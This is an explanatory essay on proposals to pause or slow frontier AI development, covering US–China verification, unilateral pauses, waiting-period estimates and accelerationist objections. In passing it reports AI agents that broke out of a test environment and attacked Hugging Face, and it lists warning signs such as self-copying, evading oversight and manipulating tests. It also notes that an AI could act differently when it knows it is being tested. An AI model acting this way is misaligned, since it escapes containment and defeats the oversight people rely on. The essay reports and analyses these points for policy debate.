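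AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make inspection harder. Scher notes that private companies do most AI development, whereas governments own nuclear weapons, and that the most dangerous AI systems may also be the most useful. He thinks it should help that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would give its owner no advantage. A government that believes the danger is real therefore has less reason to cheat.

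Good inspections can't preserve an agreement that its members no longer want. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, broke down because of tensions over Ukraine. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

### Would a small secret stock be enough?

Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the AI Futures Project's plan, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project expects the two governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It estimates that a country that hid the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In one branch of the plan's scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world has around 200 million.

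A 1.5 per cent share of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that the largest hidden cluster could have at most roughly a million chips, since about that many might remain unaccounted for. One country would have to gather nearly all of them to reach that size. Even 300,000 chips would need less than an hour to do the amount of training that MIRI's limits prohibit.

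Sceptics can therefore argue that a cheat wouldn't need many chips. Smugglers could buy some through shell companies, and a government could leave others out of its first declaration. Training also keeps getting more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, then in just over four years the container at the bottom of the table could hold enough chips for a job that takes 10,000 now. Each year's chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, so after five years a hidden site could do roughly ten times as much on the same power.

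Supporters reply that a secret project would become harder to sustain over time. AI chips usually last only a few years, and if inspectors controlled the factories, the project would struggle to replace them. Its staff would also have to keep the secret until the work was finished. To use invented rates, a project with a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year would have about a 35 per cent chance of staying hidden for ten years, and one with a 20 per cent chance each year would have about an 11 per cent chance. If better algorithms cut the time needed to two years, those chances would rise to 81 and 64 per cent, which is why the AI Futures Project's estimate that the work would take more than a decade matters so much.

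Inspection might not have to be perfect, either. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that a party that must cheat in secret will hold back if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for exposure, exceeds the gain from cheating. Even a modest chance of detection could be enough if exposure led to sanctions or the loss of a country's data centres. But a government that expected superintelligence to give it control of the world might accept almost any risk. Inspections could also raise false alarms. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers, so an honest operator's results might not match when a computation was repeated, and its rival might take that for cheating.

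MIRI counts on its research ban to slow gains in efficiency, so the search for large clusters depends on finding banned research, which is harder. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect inspection to work forever. Alexander writes that once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, an agreement that didn't rely on trust would be impossible. He wants the two countries to get what they need from the deal before then.

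A small secret project could also matter more under MIRI's halt. If everyone else stopped for twenty years, 100,000 hidden chips might be enough to build the most capable AI in the world. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the same project would have to overtake companies that had kept improving their systems openly with far more chips.

### Wagman's warning signs and brakes

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks an agreement between the two countries can work without trust or perfect inspection. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, a September 2026 commentary, Wagman argues that they should negotiate when to brake rather than how fast AI may develop. In Wagman's view, they needn't agree about censorship, privacy or military AI, since neither would gain from losing control of a system that could copy itself, evade oversight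 or help cause a biological catastrophe.

The two governments would first agree on warning signs. Wagman suggests a rapid rise in the share of AI research done by AI alone, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, an unusual jump in computing use, and methods that make it harder for people to see what a system is doing. The governments would also decide in advance which kinds of development to slow or pause when the signs showed danger outpacing safeguards. Wagman accepts that some cheating might go undetected, but aims to make it risky and expensive enough that both governments do better by complying.

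This asks much less of the two governments at the start than MIRI's plan does, and they could begin before they had found every chip. But most of her warning signs would appear inside companies, where a rival government has the least access. Power records might reveal a jump in computing use, but not a change in how much research AI does. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated the company's recent speed-up at anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the threshold for stopping were 2, American and Chinese officials could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether to stop. Evaluators inside the companies might narrow that range, but as Wagman says, they don't solve the problem between rival countries.

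Her plan also assumes that the signs will come early enough. If dangerous abilities are as hard to predict as Scher and colleagues think, a system could become dangerous before the agreed signs appeared. If the signs do give good warning, Wagman's pact would let both countries keep more of the benefits of AI in the meantime, and neither would have to accept a halt before seeing evidence that it was needed.

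## Should one side stop before the other agrees?

An agreement with inspections could take years to negotiate, but Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to take over AI research during 2027. People who want both countries to stop therefore disagree about what a company or government that already shares their view should do in the meantime. Some think it should stop at once and hope that others follow, while others think that would give the lead to whoever worries least about the danger.

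The advocates had argued about this for years. The dispute intensified on 31 October 2026, when Scott Alexander, who worked on both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, published the essay "Against SURA".

### Alexander's objection

SURA is Alexander's abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a company that takes alignment seriously must stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on. Its employees, including those who work on safety, should resign even if they think their employer is better than its competitors. A government convinced of the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress at home, even if it expects China to keep racing. Alexander's main complaint is that SURA's advocates have no plan for a race that continues anyway.

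He himself thinks a global pause would be best. He uses "Plan A" for any plan that works towards one, including MIRI's and the AI Futures Project's, and "Plan C" for what to do if there is no pause. He thinks a pause probably won't happen and that a large share of humanity's chances therefore depends on Plan C, so he wants people to prepare for that outcome while they campaign for a pause.

A global pause needs public awareness, well-informed politicians and ways to verify compliance. The fallback needs AI companies whose leaders and staff care about alignment, and if all of those people stop or resign, nobody is left to carry it out. As Mowshowitz summarises the essay, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of these beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; that racing is wrong whatever its consequences; that racing uses up valuable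 time; and that resignations help bring about a pause. He also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely.

Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doesn't think every person or group has to work on both plans just because the world as a whole should. He expects, though he is unsure, that reasonable versions of SURA would help even the fallback, and he concedes that extreme versions could damage it. He also thinks people who quit leading companies and raise the alarm obviously have an effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI and two years later was explaining the danger to the Senate. It is harder to say what the hundredth resignation would add, or whether the company would fill the post with someone who cared less.

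### The fallback

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Under this plan, the safety-minded companies first race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves. They then put all their effort into aligning one system and release it at the last moment before their less careful rivals catch up.

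Buterin objects that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalist case for an American victory. In both, people who think of themselves as the good side hurry to build a dangerous technology so that they will have room to do good with it. He cites Alexander's own essay in favor of "asymmetric weapons", such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong, whereas violence works equally well for both. Buterin thinks racing is like violence because any company or country that believes in its own good intentions can justify it.

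Alexander replied that he also prefers bargains in which everyone gains. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. Alexander accepts that these companies might fail to agree. Pace, who finds his position distasteful, objects to the analogies Alexander uses to defend backing the less bad of two companies in a race to extinction.

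People who don't share Buterin's moral objection still have reason to ask whether there would be enough time. The fallback works only if the careful companies have a lead they can use. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the anonymous writer CA23 (2026) says Anthropic is following much the same plan and will probably end up with a lead of less than a month. CA23 grants that the plan is one of the few anyone has fully worked out, and that it might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. But the fallback is meant for people who think that risk is serious, and if they are right, a month is very little time to fix misalignment.

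A joint pause would help because careful companies would then need to be ahead of only the careless ones, not each other. But it would require several competitors to agree on when the danger was greatest, just when winning seemed closest.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker takes Alexander's side for a different reason. His *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety takes money and time, so only a company with a lead and some market power can do much of it. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes it much easier to recommend carrying on. The post is also an advertisement for its sponsor, the company Mechanize, though Decker promises that his views are independent.

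### Irving's conditional pause

Three days after Alexander's essay appeared, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a straw man. Irving defends a plan that starts with one leading company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, announcing that it has stopped research into more capable AI. The company could stop only its largest training runs, or also the small experiments that lead to better methods. It would move its researchers to alignment and products rather than dismiss them. If others didn't pause in response, it would start training again.

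The company would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits every company. Later it could work with other companies and governments to strengthen the definition and adapt it to their work.

This version answers much of Alexander's objection, because the company keeps its staff and customers and can still carry out the fallback if nobody follows. But it loses time. If a company with a month's lead paused for two months and nobody followed, it would come back in second place. It would have spent those months on alignment, as the fallback also requires, but earlier and on weaker systems. Some researchers who accept the danger would rather save a pause for later, when the systems are closer to being dangerous and each month of study is more useful. They worry that a company or a public willing to pause once may not be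 willing to do it again.

AI progress could also partly catch up with its old trend after a temporary slowdown, according to a comment on an earlier essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but the most dangerous period would be shorter. The commenter thought a pause would be useful only if people used it to set up rules that would still reduce the risk after it ended.

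Whether Irving is right about the straw man depends on whom Alexander had in mind. In Alexander's own earlier dialogue, Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause grows exasperated after repeatedly explaining that America and China would both slow down, because the opponent keeps complaining about America stopping alone. "Against SURA" is aimed at people who want one side to stop alone, and some do. The executive director of PauseAI US has written that every developer has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever the others do. But the director's ideal solution is a pause by everyone, followed by agreed safety standards. Few people seem to hold the whole of SURA as Alexander defines it, with no interest in what happens next.

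### Is a promise to stop if others do easier to get?

Stop The AI Race asks less of companies than Irving does. It asks them only to promise to pause if every other lab pauses, which looks easier to obtain than an unconditional stop. A company willing to stop alone would presumably also stop alongside its rivals, and many that would never stop alone might if everyone else did. Alexander's essay relies on this reasoning.

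Irving doesn't think it is that simple. A company that makes the promise will later have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they would respond. In his experience, companies don't tend to act on that kind of evidence. Stopping unconditionally is a painful decision, but managers can make it without first working out what anyone else is doing.

Suppose five companies each promised to stop if the others did. One then cancels its large training runs but continues its small experiments, another announces a pause but refuses to admit auditors, and a third delays its next model by a month. A chief executive under pressure from investors could find a reason to say that not everyone has stopped. Conditional promises are also easy to make. At Davos in January, Dario Amodei had seemed open to a joint pause, but by 30 November he was writing that pausing was "both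 infeasible and undesirable".

Still, Irving's point shows only that the promise isn't easier in every respect. A company gives up far more by stopping than by promising to stop, and none of the leading companies has stopped. His own plan has the same problem, since the pausing company must still judge whether others have followed, but it does so after it has stopped. If the evidence is unclear, inertia favours continuing the pause, whereas a company that has only promised to stop will probably keep training. A published deadline, with a clear test of what counts as following, would leave both sides less room for excuses.

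### What would have to be true

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a global pause, and the chance of a good outcome is 90 per cent with a pause and 50 per cent without one. If a careful company keeps going, the overall chance of a good outcome is 58 per cent. Now suppose that by stopping, the company would raise the chance of a pause to 25 per cent. Stopping would improve the overall odds only if losing the company from the race lowered the chance of a good outcome without a pause by less than about 2.7 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that, for someone fairly hopeful about alignment, stopping can be a mistake even if the company's presence in the race makes only a small difference.

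Now suppose that without a global pause the chance of a good outcome is only 10 per cent. The company should stop unless its absence would cut that chance by more than about 5.3 points, or over half. Pessimists about alignment lose little by giving up a fallback they expect to fail. This explains much of the disagreement between Alexander and his critics, even where they agree that a global pause would be best but is unlikely.

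Under Irving's version, a company gives up less by stopping, because it returns to the race if nobody follows. The pause might also achieve less, since rivals have less reason to join if they know it will soon end. Nobody has good evidence of how large either effect is.

The calculation also assumes the race goes worse without the careful company. Mowshowitz thinks stopping, in moderation, could help even then, for example if rivals depend on the leader's discoveries and all slow down when the leader does.

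### MIRI and PauseAI on acting alone

MIRI favours halting alone but expects little from it. In an earlier debate, the researcher David Manheim called a halt by a single company or country "not credible without assurances". MIRI's Rob Bensinger thought that was too strong. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, he called a voluntary, temporary halt "an obviously good idea", but didn't think it would improve humanity's odds very much by itself.

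MIRI's later work gives a reason for these low expectations. Its governance team estimates that the US leads China by only about six months, so a halt that had to last decades would need China's participation almost from the start. MIRI is also unlikely to support Alexander's fallback, even if the companies involved mean well, because it is pessimistic about alignment.

PauseAI focuses on a treaty, but the executive director of PauseAI US, writing in a personal capacity, thinks unilateral pauses would still make the world safer than no pauses, because they would slow development worldwide. Critics argue that an American pause would make the world less safe, because a smaller lead would leave the United States less able to stop later, when stopping would matter most.

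Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies learn from American ones. These companies train their own models on the output of American models (distillation), and can steal algorithms or whole models. Weaker American models would give them less to copy. China would still narrow the gap, but more slowly than if it made progress independently.

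### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project's plan for the United States resembles Irving's plan for a company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published on 1 December, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal modelled on either *AI 2040* or MIRI's proposal.

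The United States would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, it would go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would look for ways to slow China down too. The project aims throughout to keep anyone from building AI that could end humanity until people know with high confidence how to do it safely. It expects this to take many years, far longer than the American lead, even if AI speeds up the safety research.

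This order reverses the one in *AI 2040*, where the two countries reach an agreement before the United States seriously regulates its own companies. The August proposals had already suggested that it might be better to start with domestic regulation.

A pause would be a more convincing signal than a speech, because a government that secretly meant to race would be reluctant to give up months of progress. But Beijing might see the pause as a trick, with the real work continuing in secret, or as a sign of weakness, and drag out the talks while its own companies caught up. The United States would also face Irving's problem of ambiguous evidence. Chinese officials might agree to talk but not to inspections, or slow down some companies and not others. Americans who had opposed the pause would call that proof that China was set on racing, and the plan has no fixed test for deciding whether they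 were right.

Alexander's complaint about having no plan for a continuing race doesn't apply here. The project knows what it would do if China refused.

### How much time would partial measures buy?

Some companies and researchers propose smaller steps that a company could take without stopping. One is a waiting period: after training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests starting with 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to a 14-day version as an experiment.

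Lifland used the AI Futures Project's computer model to estimate what these steps would achieve. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimated the effect of a stronger measure, a limit on the share of its computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable.

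| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90 day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
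| 14-day wait (Gould and Bostock) | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Six-week delay to one large training run (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research (Larsen and Dean) | The burst of rapid progress once AI improves itself | About a year |

Waiting periods cause so little delay because research continues with the previous model, which, as Gould and Bostock note, is only slightly worse. Suppose the newest model would make research twice as fast and the previous one makes it 1.8 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company still does work that would have taken 54 days with the new model, so it loses only six days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast and the previous one made it five times as fast, the company would lose 30 days. As models begin to improve faster, the gap between one model and the next widens,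 so a waiting period delays later milestones more than earlier ones.

Delaying one large training run does even less, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay, but he still considers a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress more useful. He also values the shorter wait as practice.

The estimate for the 60 to 90 day wait probably overstates its effect. It assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models. A company could make many modest improvements without triggering the wait. Each figure is the median of a wide range of results.

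The dates are even less certain. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) used an AI model to help build a variant of the AI Futures Project's model. In this variant, AI is slower to learn kinds of research judgement that are hard to measure, such as judging whether a good test result will carry over to real use. If that judgement improves as fast as in the original model, AI that can beat top experts at almost everything arrives in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. This 20-month difference is larger than that from any measure in the table.

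The cap on computing power has a larger effect because it limits the research directly. Companies would disclose how they used their chips, and an independent auditor would check. In one example, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64 per cent to 19 per cent and uses most of the difference to serve customers, so it has more to sell while its research slows. Larsen and Dean still think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to reach an international agreement.

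A 14-day wait is short enough for a company to try alone. A 60-day wait would delay Anthropic's progress toward automated research by about two months, which is more than the lead CA23 expects it to have, so Anthropic would need its American rivals to wait too. A year's delay is twice MIRI's estimate of the American lead. The US could impose the cap without China's agreement, but whether it stayed ahead would depend on how much of China's progress comes from copying American models.

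## How do those who think the danger is exaggerated answer?

Alexander and his critics all think superintelligence could be catastrophic, but accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, think the danger is exaggerated. They argue that nobody has shown that AI would turn on people, and that its benefits are large and have already begun. They expect rules written out of fear to protect the companies that are already ahead. They say that if the United States held back, the most likely disaster would be a world that runs on Chinese AI.

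### From Andreessen to Sacks

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, made most of this case in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He divided the supporters of regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely feared harm, and "bootleggers", who would profit from rules that kept competitors out. The names come from Prohibition, when a ban on alcohol suited both preachers and smugglers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes him as calling Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

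The argument soon reached legislators. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website attacking SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The website carried a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The investor David Sacks then took the argument to the White House as Donald Trump's AI and crypto czar. In August 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Sacks argued that the market was producing rival companies, open models and specialised products, rather than one superintelligence that captured all the value. Roytburg (2025) reports, in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, that Sacks blamed hostility to AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" that November.

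Sacks left his post as AI czar in March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. In May he said that stopping AI progress "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", as Bove (2026) reports in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*. In June he warned that overregulation could cost the country its lead over China, which he put at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

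In September the heads of the leading AI companies began to sound like Sacks's opponents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September asking the whole industry to slow down. The investor Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

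### How good is the evidence of danger?

When the podcaster Ezra Klein asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance that AI brings down society, Huang answered that it was "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026) adds in *Enough predictions* that Hinton had told CNN in August that such figures were a "wild guess", because nobody has enough evidence to calculate them.

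Hinton's admission is a good reason not to rely on the 10 per cent estimate, but if the evidence is too thin for that figure, it is also too thin for a lower one. Huang nevertheless told CBS News that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, in an interview that Hong (2026) quotes at length in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. His claim also doesn't extend beyond 2030, whereas MIRI names no year.

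Jensen Huang's case is stronger when he turns to past predictions. He listed several at the All-In Summit in September, and 龙 reproduces the list in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”*. He said AI was supposed to replace radiologists within five years, but hospitals now need more of them than ever. Some people had thought the early language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. Others had expected half of entry-level jobs to vanish within six to nine months.

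Huang's criticism about radiologists is fair, because Hinton did advise hospitals to stop training them. His criticism about code is weaker. Huang said it was wrong to predict that AI would write 90 per cent of code within six to twelve months, but Kokotajlo told the Senate that same month that AIs write almost all the code at Anthropic and OpenAI. The prediction came true late, and Huang more or less conceded this to Klein, when he disputed only the inference that nobody would need software engineers. Most of the predictions on Huang's list concern jobs, and a bad forecast about jobs is little evidence of whether anyone could control a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's record is more relevant. AI progress was at first slower than the group predicted, and later faster. That record is patchy, but hardly the "literally horrible" one that Huang attributes to doomers in general.

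Huang also sees nothing new in recursive self-improvement. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026) reports that he said in the Klein interview that software has always helped engineers design computers, which then run better software. He accepts that the loop is getting faster, but he relies on companies to test each product before releasing it. His advice to a company that can't control its product is "Don't ship the product", which Dina (2026) uses as a title.

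People who want a halt worry about what AI systems might do before release. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were part of an unreleased system and had broken out of a test environment. When Klein raised this, Huang said that engineers should find the cause and isolate their tests properly. If the labs could not contain their experiments at all, he said, "we have to shut the labs down".

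MIRI would agree with that sentence, but it disagrees with Huang about the facts. It thinks no laboratory could contain a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, whereas Huang thinks containment is an engineering problem that the companies can solve if they try. Huang points to Nvidia, which by his account puts about 80 per cent of its effort into verification and 20 per cent into design, and he expects AI companies to move towards the same split. That would surely help. But chip engineers can write down in advance what a correct result is, and nobody has managed to do this for everything a superintelligence should want. An AI might also behave differently if it worked out that someone was testing it, which a chip does not do.

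Part of the confidence comes from defining superintelligence differently. Huang told the summit that it already exists in narrow fields, and gave the example of a self-driving car that has a tenth as many accidents as a human driver. A system that can only drive raises few of the worries about one that outperforms people at essentially everything. Accelerationists also disagree about how close artificial general intelligence is. Sriram Krishnan, while advising the White House, called the idea that it was imminent "effectively proven wrong", but Huang said at the summit that he thought it had arrived.

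### What would a delay cost?

Many opponents of a race accept much of what accelerationists say about benefits. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told the podcast Clearer Thinking that nearly all the greatest improvements in human welfare have come from applying intelligence to problems. He said a superintelligence people could steer might bring abundance they could not otherwise reach, but he doubts that anyone can steer one yet. MIRI also expects the halt it proposes to be expensive, so Sacks's point about the economy holds, and the expense is a reason to doubt that any president would sign the plan.

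A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A ten-year delay would then lead to 600 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, equal to 7.3 per cent of the 8.2 billion people now alive. If only the lives of people now alive count, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 7.3 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, the threshold for a ten-year delay is 3.7 points. If it would prevent all of them, the threshold for a thirty-year delay is 22 points.

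Anyone who puts the risk at zero, as Huang does for 2030, will see only harm in waiting, while anyone as pessimistic as MIRI will accept even the thirty-year wait. But people who agree on every probability could still disagree about waiting because they value the outcomes differently. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. Someone else might care most about patients who would die during the wait. A third might object that no company may risk everyone's life without asking them, which is roughly what the Statement on Superintelligence meant by "strong public buy-in".

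### Regulatory capture

In August 2026 Sacks accused Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. He said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which Americans associate with slow bureaucracy. Fortune (2026) countered that many industries thrive under safety regulation, but a thriving industry can still be closed to newcomers. Whatever the motives of the people who asked for it, a company with billions in revenue can afford an approval process that would put a start-up out of business.

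Sacks also criticised Amodei's September essay. As Parekh summarises it, Amodei wanted regulation to cover every leading American developer, so that none would lose by slowing down, and he mentioned an antitrust waiver in a footnote. Sacks replied that these companies were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". In his post, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Huang made the same criticism, telling CBS News, "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have."

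Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, sees this as a test of sincerity: if the companies slow down, they never needed Washington, and if they don't, they wanted a captured regulator all along. No leading company had stopped by December. But a company that sincerely feared both superintelligence and its rivals would also have carried on, so carrying on can't show whether a company is sincere. A sincere company would also want a waiver, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products may well be illegal without one.

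Sacks has unlikely allies in Geoffrey Irving, who also thinks one company can stop by itself, and the director of PauseAI US, who thinks it has a duty to. Both would like the companies to take up Sacks's challenge. It is less clear that Sacks would want this, given his warning in June, because a voluntary slowdown would shrink the American lead as much as a compulsory one. He can hold both positions if he trusts companies more than officials to judge when slowing is worth it, or if he doesn't expect them to slow.

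Sacks would rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products do, instead of an approval process. The advantages are that officials needn't predict which systems are dangerous and start-ups don't need anyone's permission. The European Union is extending strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, which will make companies liable even if they were not careless.

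But liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. It therefore has a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability works much better for the accidents that accelerationists expect than for the extinction that MIRI fears.

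The charge of regulatory capture fits the campaigners poorly, since MIRI wants to end the work that Anthropic and OpenAI raise money to do. A halt could still entrench those companies, even if nobody intended it. Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models but no newcomer could train a better one, so today's leaders would keep their position for as long as the halt lasted. The AI Futures Project's plan would have the opposite effect.

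Sacks also questioned the independence of METR, whose estimate the AI Futures Project used as the basis for its November forecast. Amodei has proposed giving outside evaluators such as METR desks, badges and company laptops inside the laboratories. The evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control, apart from redactions for reasons such as security and commercial confidentiality, and could object publicly if a redaction mattered. Sacks's doubt is still fair, because an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to be tactful, but evaluators with less access would know less.

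### A world that runs on Chinese AI

Accelerationists often mean something different by "winning" than MIRI does. For Sacks, the United States wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, models and software. He is describing a competition for customers, not a race that ends when someone builds a superintelligence, so he would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than push China to make its own.

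A country could compete for customers in this way and still forbid superintelligence, much as Tegmark suggests with his "tool AI". MIRI's plan is harder to reconcile with such competition because the plan would also stop new general-purpose models, including Chinese ones. The United States would therefore not fall behind in capability, but it might still lose the market. Huang told Klein that 80 per cent of American start-ups use open Chinese models, and many might keep them if nobody could train better ones.

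Sacks has also dismissed treaties. He appeared on Fox News on 16 September, during a segment about Bernie Sanders's call for an AI treaty with China. According to a forum user's summary, *My interview with @IngrahamAngle last night* (SmokingJoe, 2026), Sacks has argued that the leading laboratories can slow down without global pacts that China is unlikely to join. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, went further after Sanders shared a platform with two Chinese scientists in April, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation "set the global standard".

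If China refuses to join, MIRI's agreement never takes effect, and American companies lose nothing under it. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a country that stops first and hopes China will follow. Bessent's objection is about who is in charge, and no inspection regime could answer it, because MIRI's draft gives China a veto. Someone who thinks the United States should never share that power will reject the draft even if China would keep every promise in it. Huang told Klein that the two countries should cooperate on AI safety, since a failure in either would hurt everyone.

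### Who profits from which story?

Much of the quarrel is about motives. On 14 September, Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Two days later he called the panic a political ploy. He suggested that the researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had helped set off the panic, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Huang thought that company leaders who talk about the end of the world "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", though he said he didn't know what they were.

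Some of the people giving these warnings were willing to lose money to do so. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later backed down and let former staff keep their shares. MIRI and PauseAI have interests of their own, since they depend on donors and public alarm, but they sell no AI, and calling for a ban would be an unlikely way to sell more of it. The motives of Amodei and Altman are harder to judge, because an approval process might both reduce the danger and suit their companies.

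Accelerationists have interests of their own. A treaty that restricted AI chips would hurt Nvidia more than almost any other company, and Nvidia has called export controls "misguided". In July Huang said that American companies should be free to use Chinese models, and that good open models from anywhere increase the demand for computing (transcript in 林, 2026, *黄仁勋：未来的世界必然是开源与闭源模型并存*). He may well believe this, but Nvidia gains from chip sales to China and from the spread of Chinese models in America. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, and the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) argues that he steered policy to the industry's benefit.

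The industry also spends heavily on politics. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a campaign fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who favour AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that technology billionaires talked Trump out of an executive order on AI in May 2026.

Companies also did much to persuade Washington to race China. Transformer traces this effort to 2017, when Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, the head of Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win the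 AI war. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than thirty times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules.

Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that worries about catastrophic risk and has close links with Anthropic, so it isn't a neutral source either. Even so, it reports that people alarmed by AI helped spread the idea of a race with China. Biden administration officials restricted chip sales to China partly because they thought artificial general intelligence might be near. Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, and soon after started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. Amodei now asks everyone to slow down but still wants to keep advanced chips out of China.

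## How do those who accept the danger but want to stay ahead of China answer?

Some people who want the United States to stay ahead of China are nearly as alarmed about AI as those who want a halt. They expect superintelligence within a few years and think a hurried developer could lose control of it. But they would rather use an American lead to slow down safely than rely on an agreement with China.

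### A lead to spend on safety

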